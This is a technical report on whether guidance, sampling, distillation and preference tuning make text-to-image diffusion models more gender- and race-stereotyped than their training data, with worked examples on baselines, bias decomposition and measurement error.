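# Do guidance, sampling, distillation and preference tuning make image generators more stereotyped than their training data?

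## How image generators turn a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" names no gender, but the picture will nearly always show someone who looks like a man or a woman, so the generator has to supply a gender. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, gave five wordings of this prompt to four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of openly released generators, and made 100 pictures with each version. A face-analysis program sorted the people by apparent gender and labelled 96 to 97% of those in each version's pictures as men.

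Pictures of engineers are an extreme case, but a skew towards men is common. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) covers 67 occupations in Midjourney, a commercial generator. A man appeared in 73.9% of the pictures when the prompt named no gender.

A skew can only be seen across many pictures, so it is measured by the group share, the percentage of pictures for a prompt that show a given group. A generator has a skewed association when a prompt tends to produce an attribute it does not mention, such as men for "engineer" or revealing clothes for "woman". Amplification is a stronger claim, that the output is more skewed than a stated baseline, and whether it holds can depend on the baseline. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 2025 labour statistics in which men made up 80.7% of US engineers. Stable Diffusion's pictures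 of engineers show a larger share of men than that, so they amplify the skew in the workforce. But the model learned from captioned pictures, and if 96% of the relevant ones showed men, it has only copied their skew.

### Training: adding noise and learning to remove it

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, the type of generator that most research on this subject examines. Training requires a very large number of captioned pictures, 2.3 billion for the first version of Stable Diffusion. In each training step, the program takes one picture, picks a noise level, and mixes in random noise at that level. A low level makes the picture grainy, and at the highest level none of it is visible. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise that was added. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

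Many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the noise prediction that minimizes expected squared error corresponds to the average of those clean pictures, weighted by how probable each one is. So removing the predicted noise moves a noisy picture towards pictures that are more probable for that caption.

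This direction is called the score. If every possible picture were a point on a map, and the height of the ground were its probability, the score would be an arrow at each point showing the steepest way uphill. More exactly, the score is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability, and each noise level has its own map. A network that learns to predict noise also learns to estimate the score, because its noise prediction is an estimate of the score with the sign reversed, multiplied by the size of the noise.

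Some newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, use a closely related method called flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move to become a clean one. Lai and colleagues treat the two methods as different descriptions of the same process. The distinction will rarely matter for group shares.

### Generation: from random noise to a picture

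To make a new picture, the program starts from pure random noise, which a procedure called the sampler turns into a picture step by step. At each step, the network predicts the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes into the next step. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) describes one step as the sum of a rescaled copy of the current noisy picture, a push along the score, and some new random noise. The coarse structure of the picture emerges first and the detail later. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed representation of the picture, which a second network expands at the end.

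A user can usually choose the number of steps. The original method took about 1,000, each requiring a run of the network. A later sampler, DDIM, reduced this to as few as 20 without much loss of quality (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026, *How I Met Your Bias*). Gupta and Brown used 30 steps for their images of engineers. Using fewer steps increases numerical error, because the path from noise to picture is curved and longer straight steps stray further from it.

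Adding new random noise at each step is optional. If the sampler does so, two runs from the same starting noise can produce different pictures. Otherwise the sampler is deterministic, so the model, prompt, settings and starting noise together determine the picture, including the gender of the engineer. The group share is then the fraction of possible starting noises that the sampler turns into a picture of a man. Changing the settings can make some of those starting noises produce a picture of a woman instead, or the reverse, without changing the trained network. Roos and colleagues found that sampler settings alone could both raise and lower skew in this way.

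Ideally, this process adds no skew. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that if the network is exactly right, and the steps are small and numerous enough, the output follows the distribution the model was meant to learn. If men appear in 80% of the training pictures that fit a prompt, they would appear in about 80% of the generated ones. The output can therefore be more skewed than the training data only if something departs from this ideal. The network may have learned the pictures imperfectly, the steps may be too few, or someone may have deliberately changed the direction in which the sampler moves, as nearly everyone does.

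### Guidance

Pictures generated from the model's unmodified prediction for a prompt often match the prompt poorly. *Generative Models*, a 2026 textbook treatment, gives this as the reason for artificially strengthening the prompt's influence. It describes its preferred technique for doing so, classifier-free guidance, as a standard component of modern diffusion and flow matching models.

Ho and Salimans introduced the technique. It requires a small change to training: for some of the examples, typically one in ten, the program replaces the caption with an empty one, the null prompt. The same network thus learns two kinds of prediction, one for pictures that fit a given prompt and one for pictures in general. During generation the sampler asks for both at every step, which doubles the number of network runs, and combines them:

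guided prediction = null-prompt prediction + w × (prompted prediction − null-prompt prediction)

The first term pulls towards any probable picture, whatever its subject. The bracket is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale, w, sets how much of that change goes into the result. At w = 0 the bracket drops out and the sampler ignores the prompt. At w = 1 the two null-prompt terms cancel, leaving the prompted prediction with no extra guidance. Above 1, the result overshoots the prompted prediction. For example, if the null-prompt prediction at one point in the picture is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, the result is 0.3 with w = 1 and 0.95 with w = 7.5.

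Users raise w so that the picture shows more clearly what they asked for. The defaults that Kim and colleagues list are well above 1: 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer open model. Video generators use the same formula, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) sets out. Raising w makes the pictures less varied and often worsens their colour, which *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) describes as oversaturated at high scales.

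Ho and Salimans measured the trade with a model that took class labels, such as a breed of dog, in place of written prompts. They used two standard yardsticks. The Inception score rises when a classifier can recognize the pictures confidently, and FID measures the distance between the generated pictures as a set and real ones, so lower is better. These are their results with 256 steps:

| Guidance scale (w) | Inception score | FID |
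|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra guidance) | 82 | 7.3 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 421 | 21.5 |

A little guidance brought the generated set closer to the real one. More guidance kept making individual pictures easier to recognize but moved the set as a whole further from the real one. Guidance scales don't transfer directly from a class-label model to a text-to-image one, so this result doesn't establish 1.3 as the right setting for Stable Diffusion. Still, the experiment shows that guidance can make pictures look better while making their variety less faithful to the real set. Ho and Salimans warned that losing variety could do harm where the data underrepresent some part of the whole. The bracketed term in the formula includes every difference between the two predictions. Those differences may involve gender as well as hard hats, so a higher w can change group shares.

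Papers use different scales for guidance. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the null-prompt prediction. This is the same calculation with the scale shifted by one, so their w = 0 means no extra guidance. Roos and colleagues write it that way too, and so does *RadAG* (2026), a paper on steering generation with rewards. This report uses w = 1 for no extra guidance and adds 1 to the figures from such papers, so the 1.3 in the table was 0.3 in the original. "Guidance 0" without a formula is especially ambiguous, because it can mean either the plain prompted prediction or a sampler that ignores the prompt altogether.

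### Distillation, reward models and preference tuning

Developers often train a finished generator further, for speed or for looks.

Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to imitate a slow one, the teacher. Lai and colleagues describe the aim as reproducing the teacher's path from noise to picture, or its overall range of output, in one or a few steps. The student is not necessarily smaller than the teacher.

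A reward model is a separate model that scores a picture for a given prompt. It usually learns from pairs of pictures in which a person has marked the better one, and it is trained to give that picture the higher score. Only the difference between the scores matters. In the standard formula, a difference of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring picture.

Preference tuning trains the generator further, either to raise its score from a reward model or to match human choices directly. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the original model. If the penalty is weak, training can raise the score while reducing variety, and can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the generator on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other.

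### Where a skew can enter

Put in order, the stages are these, and each of them can change group shares:

1. The data fix which people appear under which captions, and how often.
2. The base model learns those pictures more or less accurately, and may learn rare combinations less well than common ones.
3. Guidance and the sampler decide how the trained network's predictions become pictures.
4. Distillation replaces the teacher with a student that may not reproduce everything the teacher could make.
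5. Preference tuning shifts the output towards pictures that score well, whoever happens to be in them.

The order is slightly artificial, because guidance and sampling happen each time someone makes a picture and can act on a distilled or preference-tuned model as well as on the base model. They are also the easiest to test, because a tester with access to the settings can change one at a time without altering the network.

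Commercial services can rewrite a prompt before any of this happens. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, made 50 pictures for each of 30 professions with each generator. For "CEO", two Stability AI models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, produced only pictures of men, while 22% of the pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed men. A likely reason is that OpenAI's service was rewriting the prompts, as its responses showed. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic, and it kept rewriting even when asked to leave the prompt alone. The share of each group in pictures from such a service therefore reflects both the rewriting and the image model.

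Averages across generators can hide differences between them. In Hammad and Sowah's pooled results, 77.75% of engineers are men, close to the share among US engineers. But the pool includes DALL-E 3, which showed more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions, so the match is probably a coincidence produced by averaging.

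## Choosing the baseline for a claim of amplification

Suppose a generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. That is 40 points below an even split, and about 9 points below the 19.3% in the US workforce of 2025. Against the training data it could be 15 points too low or exactly right, depending on which training pictures go into the comparison. Each baseline supports a different claim:

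| Baseline | What a more skewed output shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures whose captions contain the word | The output shows the group less often than the training pictures for that word | Whether the model distorted anything, because prompts and captions differ |
| Training pictures with captions like the prompt (the matched training baseline) | The generator departs from its data for prompts of this kind | Which stage caused it |
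| Workforce statistics | The pictures misrepresent who does the job | Whether the data or the model is the source |
| Equal shares | The output is unbalanced | Whether any stage made it worse |
| The same model at w = 1 | Guidance increased the skew | Whether the unguided model was already skewed |
| The teacher, or the model before tuning | Distillation or tuning increased the skew | Whether the earlier model followed its data |

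Comparing a model's output with its training pictures requires access to those pictures. This is a good reason to study Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. The last two comparisons require only the models.

### Stable Diffusion against LAION

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with LAION for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts without gender words (a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work). They also drew 500 training pictures at random from those in LAION whose captions mention the occupation. They used a classifier to label apparent gender in both sets, keeping only pictures with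 a single face and a confident label.

Their measure, which they took from earlier work on bias in image recognition, is

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Each term is a distance from an even split, so a positive result means that the output is further from even than the data. They averaged this over occupations and then over the four prompts.

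In the paper's opening example, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. But the 25% combines pictures with two kinds of caption. Women appear in 40% of the pictures whose captions indicate gender, through a word like "female", a pronoun or a first name, and in 10% of the rest. The test prompt has no such indicator. If the baseline includes only pictures whose captions also lack one, amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

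The two sorts of caption differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the LAION sample, 68% of the captions for female mechanics indicated gender, against 30% for male mechanics. Women made up 17.6% of all the mechanics. If those rates hold, removing every caption that indicates gender would leave a set with about 9% women. A model that had learned this set perfectly would produce the same share of women for a prompt that doesn't mention gender. Comparing that share with the 17.6% for all the mechanics would show nearly 9 points of amplification where none had occurred.

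Gender words are not the only mismatch. LAION captions containing "president" refer to the heads of companies, cricket boards and charities, while the generated presidents look like heads of state, often American ones. To correct for such differences, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to turn captions and prompts into lists of numbers, and kept the 500 captions closest to each prompt. Average similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.385 to 0.704. Average amplification, in percentage points, fell with each correction:

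| Training captions used | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender indicators | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

So about two thirds of the apparent amplification came from comparing prompts with captions unlike them.

They also tried the reverse, keeping the training pictures the same and using their captions as prompts, with ten new pictures per caption. For version 1.4, amplification dropped to 0.68 points. That figure is a little low because more than half the captions indicate a gender, which the model nearly always followed. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. This is probably the paper's best evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the shares in its data when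 prompts look like its training captions, though few people write prompts that way.

### How far to trust the matched baseline

Matching doesn't remove all of the amplification. With both restrictions, version 1.4 still amplified by 8.72 points on the portrait prompt, compared with 1.11 on the face prompt. Amplification was statistically distinguishable from zero for the portrait and "at work" prompts, but not for the other two. The remainder could come from the base model, guidance, imperfect matching or the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, which OpenAI trained separately on data it has not released. Kim and colleagues point out that this study used a single guidance scale, so the effect of guidance can't be separated from the other possible causes.

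In the full results, women make up 20.6% of engineers in the training pictures, but between 0 and 2.6% in the pictures from version 1.4, depending on the prompt. Only version 1.5 with the face prompt comes close to the 10% in the opening example. If 10% is the right figure for captions without gender indicators, most of these prompts amplified the skew among engineers even against the fairer baseline.

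A more serious problem is that Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose skew changed direction between the data and the output. Five did so for every prompt and both versions: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Women appear in 65.2% of the training pictures of supervisors but in no more than 18.3% of version 1.4's pictures. The average therefore omits a change of at least 46.9 points, among the largest in the study. Including it wouldn't have helped much, because the formula only compares distances from an even split. If women go from 35% to 65%, it gives zero.

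Which occupations are excluded also depends on the prompt. Women appear in 30.2% of the training pictures of surgeons, but in 82.5% of version 1.4's pictures for the face prompt and 15.6% for the portrait prompt, so surgeons are included for only one of the two prompts. Matching changes T, so it could also change which occupations are excluded, and some of the fall in the table might come from averaging over different occupations.

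Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. For mechanics, version 1.4 produced 1.6% women with the face prompt and 35.3% with the "at work" prompt. Compared with the same unmatched baseline of 17.6%, the face prompt amplified the imbalance by 16 points and the "at work" prompt reduced it by nearly 18. Anyone testing a generator should check the results for each prompt and occupation before the mean.

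In a job where most of the pictures show men, dropping the captions with gender indicators removes proportionally more women, so matching makes the baseline more skewed and the measured amplification smaller. This doesn't make the method circular, because a model that had learned exactly which pictures go with which captions should, for a prompt that leaves gender out, reproduce the share of women among captions that leave it out. But even when matching shows no amplification, the model may have copied the most skewed part of its data, and a user who types "engineer" still sees a smaller share of women than in the full data.

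It is also unclear how closely the training captions should match the prompt. The network learns from every caption containing "engineer", and presumably applies some of what it learns from the gendered ones to the others. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the language model used to choose the 500 nearest captions may itself be biased. A caption search also misses pictures of engineers whose captions don't use the word. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, contrast this approach with that of Friedrich and colleagues, who selected LAION pictures by how well the image matched the prompt and did report amplification. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems fair.

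*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 survey, still uses the unmatched comparison. It defines amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, and gives the example of engineers who are 25% women in the training set but 10% women in the output. The example fits that definition, but it doesn't show that the model distorted what it learned.

Another approach tests how well the data predict the output across many terms. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a smaller LAION collection. They counted how often each gender appears in pictures whose captions contain a given term, and found that a linear fit on these counts predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that the data matter a great deal. It is weaker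 evidence about amplification, because a fit measures whether output skew follows data skew, not whether the two are equal. The fit would be perfect even if every skew in the output were twice the skew in the data.

### Workforce figures

Many studies report amplification without examining training data. Gupta and Brown define an "amplification gap" as the percentage of women in the generated pictures minus the percentage in the US workforce. Averaged over 20 occupations, the gap ranged from −20.4 points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to −31.2 for Stable Diffusion XL. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for 365 occupations and five newer models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families. These models exaggerated male majorities more consistently than female ones. Depending on the model,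 the men's share was higher in the pictures than in the workforce for 79 to 88% of mostly male occupations, while the women's share was higher for only 41 to 63% of mostly female occupations.

These findings show what users see, but they can't show that a model amplified its data, because it may have copied a skew that was already there. A comparison with the real world can also hide amplification. If women made up 30% of the engineers in a model's training pictures but 19% of those it generated, its output would match the 2025 workforce almost exactly while amplifying the skew in its data. As Seshadri and colleagues explain, comparing output with training data tests whether the model reflects the data, while comparing it with the real world tests how well the data and the model together reflect reality.

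Workforce figures can also be hard to match to a prompt. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor or a housekeeping cleaner, and in the US about 29% of janitors and 89% of housekeeping cleaners are women. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%, which they say to treat with caution. Their 48% for "scientist" combines physicists, about 20% of whom are women, with psychologists, about 75% of whom are. The gap for scientists is 30 to 47 points, so some gap would remain even with a fairly different reference figure, but most of it could disappear if the pictures all represent physicists.

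The choice of formula also matters. Women make up 92% of US hair stylists but 31% of those in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures. Gupta and Brown report this as a gap of −61 points. Under the rule in the 365-occupation study, it counts as bias "reduced", because the majority group in the workforce has a smaller share in the pictures. The distance formula gives |31 − 50| − |92 − 50| = −23, which is also a reduction. Reporting the signed change in the group's share alongside both percentages avoids this confusion.

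Equal shares are simpler to use because they require no data about the world or the training set. They suit a developer who has decided that images from a plain prompt should show men and women equally often. They are of little use as a baseline for amplification, because any uneven output misses the target, even if it is more balanced than the training data.

### What a base model adds by itself

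Prompts and guidance make it hard to see what the base model does alone, so some researchers remove both by training an unconditional model on data of known composition. Such a model takes no prompt and learns to produce pictures like those in its training set.

Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained one diffusion model on 70,000 faces, 55.3% of them women, and found that the majority grew to 58% in the output. They trained a second model on 28,760 Black and White faces, and the majorities again grew, with White faces rising from 57.47% of the data to 66% of the output and men from 51.4% to 54%.

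Perera and Patel then trained models on balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 pictures, and the outputs were still often skewed. The gender skew had no consistent direction. Models trained on subsets of the first collection produced mostly women with 300 or 10,000 pictures, but more men with 1,000. The racial skew consistently favored White faces over Black ones and was most extreme at 5,000 and 10,000 pictures. A balanced set has no majority to amplify, so something in the training created these skews. Perera and Patel suggest that models trained on few pictures reproduce some of them more often than others, but that can't easily explain why the racial skew was worst in the larger sets.

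Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, attribute amplification to the network's depth. They trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that is 58.32% women, and varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that compress a noisy picture into a more abstract representation. Women made up 59.67% of the generated faces with two blocks, 62.78% with four and 71.15% with six. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 59.15% women, so size alone doesn't account for the increase. They saw the same pattern with handwritten sixes and nines mixed in unequal proportions.

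Their explanation treats a trained model as a landscape whose valleys represent remembered training pictures, and generation as rolling downhill into one of them. More abstract representations make the landscape smoother, so neighbouring valleys merge. If a merged valley covers three pictures of women and two of men, the result will probably look like a woman every time, rather than three times in five. Yet the deeper models also scored higher on a standard measure of visual diversity, so a tester can't conclude from varied-looking pictures that the group shares have held steady.

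Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found only small shifts. They also trained unconditional diffusion models on CelebA, generated 10,000 pictures, and ran the same classifier on these and on held-out real pictures. The share changed by 0.71 percentage points on average for clear-cut attributes, such as gender, and by 3.25 points for matters of degree, such as smiling or looking young. Many faces lie close to the classifier's cut-off for the second kind of attribute, so a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it.

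Hakemi and colleagues found a gender shift of almost 13 points, while Zhang and colleagues, using the same collection, found an average shift of less than one point for attributes of that kind. The two studies used different architectures and training, and Zhang and colleagues varied the width of their networks rather than the depth. They found larger shifts in a smaller model. These results suggest that an unguided model can follow its data closely but doesn't always. All of these models are far smaller than commercial text-to-image generators, so the size of the effect in those generators is still uncertain.

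### Dividing a total into stages

Once a baseline is fixed, the total gap can be split up. Kim and colleagues do this for guidance. They compare the group share at the guidance scale in use with a target, and insert the share at a reference scale between the two:

total bias = (share at w − share at reference scale) + (share at reference scale − target share)

The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. The target can be either the share in the data or an equal share. For an ordinary model, the reference is w = 1.

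In an invented example, women appear in 25% of the matched training pictures of engineers, 22% of those generated at w = 1, and 10% of those generated at the default scale. The model bias is 22 − 25 = −3 points, the guidance bias is 10 − 22 = −12 points, and the total is −15 points, so guidance accounts for four fifths of the drop.

Suppose closer matching then shows that the right baseline was 10%. The model bias becomes +12, the guidance bias is still −12, and the total is zero. A tester who compared only the data with the finished output would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed, because the two large biases cancel out. If the target is equal shares instead, the model bias is −28 and the guidance bias is still −12. The guidance bias doesn't depend on the target, so someone without the training data can still measure it.

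Kim and colleagues assume that an ordinary model at w = 1 matches its training data, so its model bias would be zero when those data are the target. The experiments on unconditional models are a reason to check this assumption when the training data are available.

The same arithmetic extends to later stages:

total = (base model at w = 1 − data) + (guided − unguided) + (student − teacher) + (tuned − untuned)

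Each bracket must start at the share where the previous one ended, so that the intermediate shares cancel and the brackets add up to the gap between the data and the finished generator. Everything except the stage being measured must stay fixed, including the prompts, the classifier and the sampler settings.

The total doesn't depend on the order of the stages, but the size of each part does. Suppose that preference tuning changes the invented engineers as follows:

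| Women among engineers | w = 1 | Default scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 22% | 10% |
| After preference tuning | 14% | 5% |

The share falls by 17 points, from 22% to 5%. If guidance is counted first, it removes 12 points and tuning removes 5, but if tuning is counted first, it removes 8 and guidance removes 9. Both splits are correct. One reason they differ is that a share cannot fall below zero, so a stage has less to remove when another has already removed a lot.

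Which account to use depends on what someone could change. A user of the tuned generator who turned guidance down to w = 1 would recover 9 points. A developer who went back to the untuned model at the default scale would recover 5. Doing both would recover 17, 3 more than the sum of the separate gains, and those 3 points can't be attributed to either stage alone. Finding this out requires measuring all four combinations of model and guidance scale.

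## Measuring skew and prompt fidelity in generated images

Each bracket in that sum is a difference between two group shares, and each share is an estimate from a limited number of pictures, usually with a program deciding who is in them. A careful measurement has six steps:

1. Write prompts that leave the attribute open, with several wordings for each subject.
2. Fix the starting noise and every setting except the one under test.
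3. Generate enough pictures to detect a change of the size that matters.
4. Label the pictures, and record how many had no usable label.
5. Correct the group share for the labeller's error rate.
6. Report the share with an interval.

### Prompts, seeds and settings

Even when prompts left out gender words, the share of women among the mechanics that Seshadri and colleagues generated depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, asked for the face of "an individual", "a human being", "one person" and "a person", and got markedly different gender shares from these near-synonyms. A result from one wording may not hold for another, so it is safer to use several and to choose them before seeing any results.

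Some prompts name one attribute and leave others open. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) scores only the open attributes. For "a male computer programmer", it measures skew in ethnicity, age and appearance but not in gender.

The seed is the number that determines the random starting noise. Reusing the same seeds at each setting lets the tester compare pictures in pairs, as Kim and colleagues do when they follow a seed across guidance scales. Suppose 75 of 500 pictures show women at one setting and 50 of 500 at another, a drop of 5 percentage points. If the two sets used different seeds, the 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 9 points. If they used the same 500 seeds, and 30 pictures changed from a woman to a man while 5 changed the other way, the interval narrows to about 3 to 7 points, because the other 465 seeds gave the same gender both times.

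Roos and colleagues changed one sampler setting at a time in some of their experiments, and acknowledge that this can miss interactions between settings. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead ran each distilled model at its recommended settings and compared it with the slower model it replaces. This comparison shows what a user would notice after switching models, but because the number of steps and the guidance can both differ, it can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the new settings.

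### How many pictures are enough

If 10 of 100 pictures show women, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share is about 5% to 18%. Roos and colleagues also use this method, which treats each picture as an independent draw and gives intervals that are slightly too wide.

| Women found | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 10 of 100 | 5% to 18% |
| 50 of 500 | 7.5% to 13% |
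| 100 of 1,000 | 8% to 12% |

Detecting a change takes more pictures than estimating a single share. A tester using different seeds at each setting needs nearly 700 pictures per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 15% to 10%.

Park and colleagues made ten pictures for each of their 1,024 prompts. That is reasonable for an average over all the prompts, but the result for any single prompt is very unreliable. The opposite mistake is to make thousands of pictures from a handful of prompts and treat the narrow interval as if it covered all occupations. Yin and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole subjects when they calculate intervals, so 64 pictures of one subject don't count as 64 subjects.

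### Labelling error

Most studies use a program to label the people in the pictures. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Roos and colleagues asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about the person's gender. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied video in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They took 16 frames from each clip and combined the votes of three vision-language models, because single models often gave unstable labels or reported attributes that weren't there.

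Even a small labelling error rate matters when one group is rare. Suppose 10% of the generated images show women, and the labeller mislabels 5% of women and 5% of men. In every 100 images, it correctly labels 9.5 of the 10 women but also labels 4.5 of the 90 men as women, so the measured share is 14%. If the baseline is a reliable 14%, the generator has amplified the skew by 4 points, but the measurement shows no amplification.

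Using the same labeller on both sets reduces the problem. A true 14% in the training pictures would be measured as 17.6%, so the measured gap would be 3.6 points instead of 4. The error distorts the comparison most when the baseline comes from another source, such as workforce statistics.

If the two error rates are known, the tester can reverse the calculation:

corrected share = (measured share − share of men labelled as women) / (share of women labelled correctly − share of men labelled as women)

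Here the corrected share is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10. The ends of the interval need the same correction, so for 14 apparent women in 100 pictures, 8% to 22% becomes roughly 3% to 19%. The corrected interval still doesn't account for uncertainty about the error rates.

Teo and colleagues tested how much classifier error matters in practice. They had people label about 9,000 pictures from each of two GANs, an older type of image generator, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. A classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged one GAN's gender share by 4.98% of its true value, which would be about 3 percentage points on a share of 60%. A correction based on the classifier's error rates reduced the error to 0.62%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, which classifier error could have produced.

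The correction works only if the error rates hold for the pictures in question. A labeller that is less accurate on one model's pictures can create a false difference between two models. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, an extra 5 points of error on one side of a comparison produced a false shift of about 3 points on average. When people checked 1,000 of the study's pictures for color, the labeller was 3 points less accurate on the fast models that had changed most, with an interval from 8 points less to 2 points more. Yin and colleagues read this as no evidence of a difference, but the interval is too wide to rule out a false shift of several points, which would matter for the smallest effects they measured but not the largest.

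### Checking labellers against people

Seshadri and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that CLIP's gender labels agree with human ones and are over 95% accurate on FairFace, a collection of real photographs. Cai and colleagues had three annotators review 400 generated videos. The majority agreed with the program on 99.0% of the videos for gender but only 83.3% for ethnicity. These figures may be a little high, because the annotators checked whether each video matched the attribute in its prompt, which is probably easier than labelling it from scratch. Park and colleagues found high agreement between their labeller and two other models, but this is weaker evidence because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

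A person in a generated image has no gender or race beyond what viewers perceive, so a labeller's accuracy can only mean its agreement with human judgments, which may also rely on stereotypes. Most of these labellers allow only two genders.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tried to base their labels on how people describe themselves. They used CLIP to calculate an average representation for each of eight groups from portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, then gave each generated picture the label of the nearest average. This still forces every picture into one of the eight groups. They also considered measuring skin tone, but the estimates were very sensitive to lighting and shading, and skin tone leaves out features such as hair texture. This sensitivity is especially relevant to guidance, because a high guidance scale changes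 a picture's colors and could change the measured skin tone of the same apparent person.

### Pictures without a clear face

Many studies discard pictures that are hard to label. Roos and colleagues kept a Stable Diffusion picture only if their program detected exactly one face, with over 95% confidence and at least 10 pixels from every border. This improves the labels but can distort the measured share of each gender. A filter that removes pictures of people who are facing away, wearing a mask or standing with others will remove more of one gender if the generator shows that gender in those ways more often.

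Suppose a face filter discards 300 of 1,000 pictures because they show no clear face, and 10% of the other 700 show women. The share of women in the full set could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on who is in the discarded pictures. The extremes are unlikely, but the discard rate can also change with the setting under test. At 20 steps, Roos and colleagues had 6,045 usable pictures without added noise and 3,212 with a large amount of noise, a difference they attribute to the face filter.

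The simplest protection is to report the discard rate for every setting and have people label a sample of the discarded pictures. Yin and colleagues also repeat their analysis with "unknown" as a separate category to see whether the result changes.

### Measures of skew

The table applies the common measures to 100 labelled pictures of engineers, 90 of men and 10 of women.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here | What it leaves out |
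|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype-matching share | Matching pictures / all labelled pictures | 0.90 | Differences among the pictures that don't match |
| Range across settings | Highest group share − lowest | Needs several settings | Which setting raised the share |
| Gender balance | (men − women) / total | 0.80 | How many pictures had no label |
| Deviation from equal shares | Group share − 1 / number of groups | −0.40 for women | Whether any stage made the skew worse |
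| Simpson's diversity index | 1 − sum of squared shares | 0.18 | Which group is the majority |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of absolute differences from a reference set | 0.15 from a set with 25% women | Which groups gained |

Roos and colleagues use the stereotype-matching share as the main measure in their experiments. It is easy to interpret for one prompt, but its average over prompts, like average amplification, can hide changes that cancel out.

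The range across settings can be large even when the true share is the same at every setting. With a true share of 10% and 100 pictures at each of five guidance scales, chance alone produces an average range of about 7 percentage points. The range therefore needs its own uncertainty interval, and it is best to report the share at each setting as well.

Cai and colleagues use the gender balance, which rescales the group share to run from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). A value of 0.5 means three men for every woman, and a change of 0.10 means that 5% of the pictures have switched gender.

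For ethnicity, they measure each group's deviation from an equal share. With seven groups, an equal share is 14.3%, so a group that never appears scores −0.143, while a group that fills every picture scores 0.857. A small negative score can therefore mean that a group is nearly absent. Park and colleagues use a single score from 0 to 1 for the overall distance from equal shares. Such scores are too high in small samples. With ten pictures, a generator that was equally likely to depict men or women would score about 0.25 on average, because ten pictures seldom split five and five.

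Simpson's index is the probability that two pictures drawn at random show different groups. It can fall even as the largest group shrinks. If the shares of four groups change from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 66%, 34%, 0% and 0%, the index falls from 0.48 to 0.45, because two groups have vanished. Cai and colleagues report the index with each group's deviation, which shows which groups gained or lost share.

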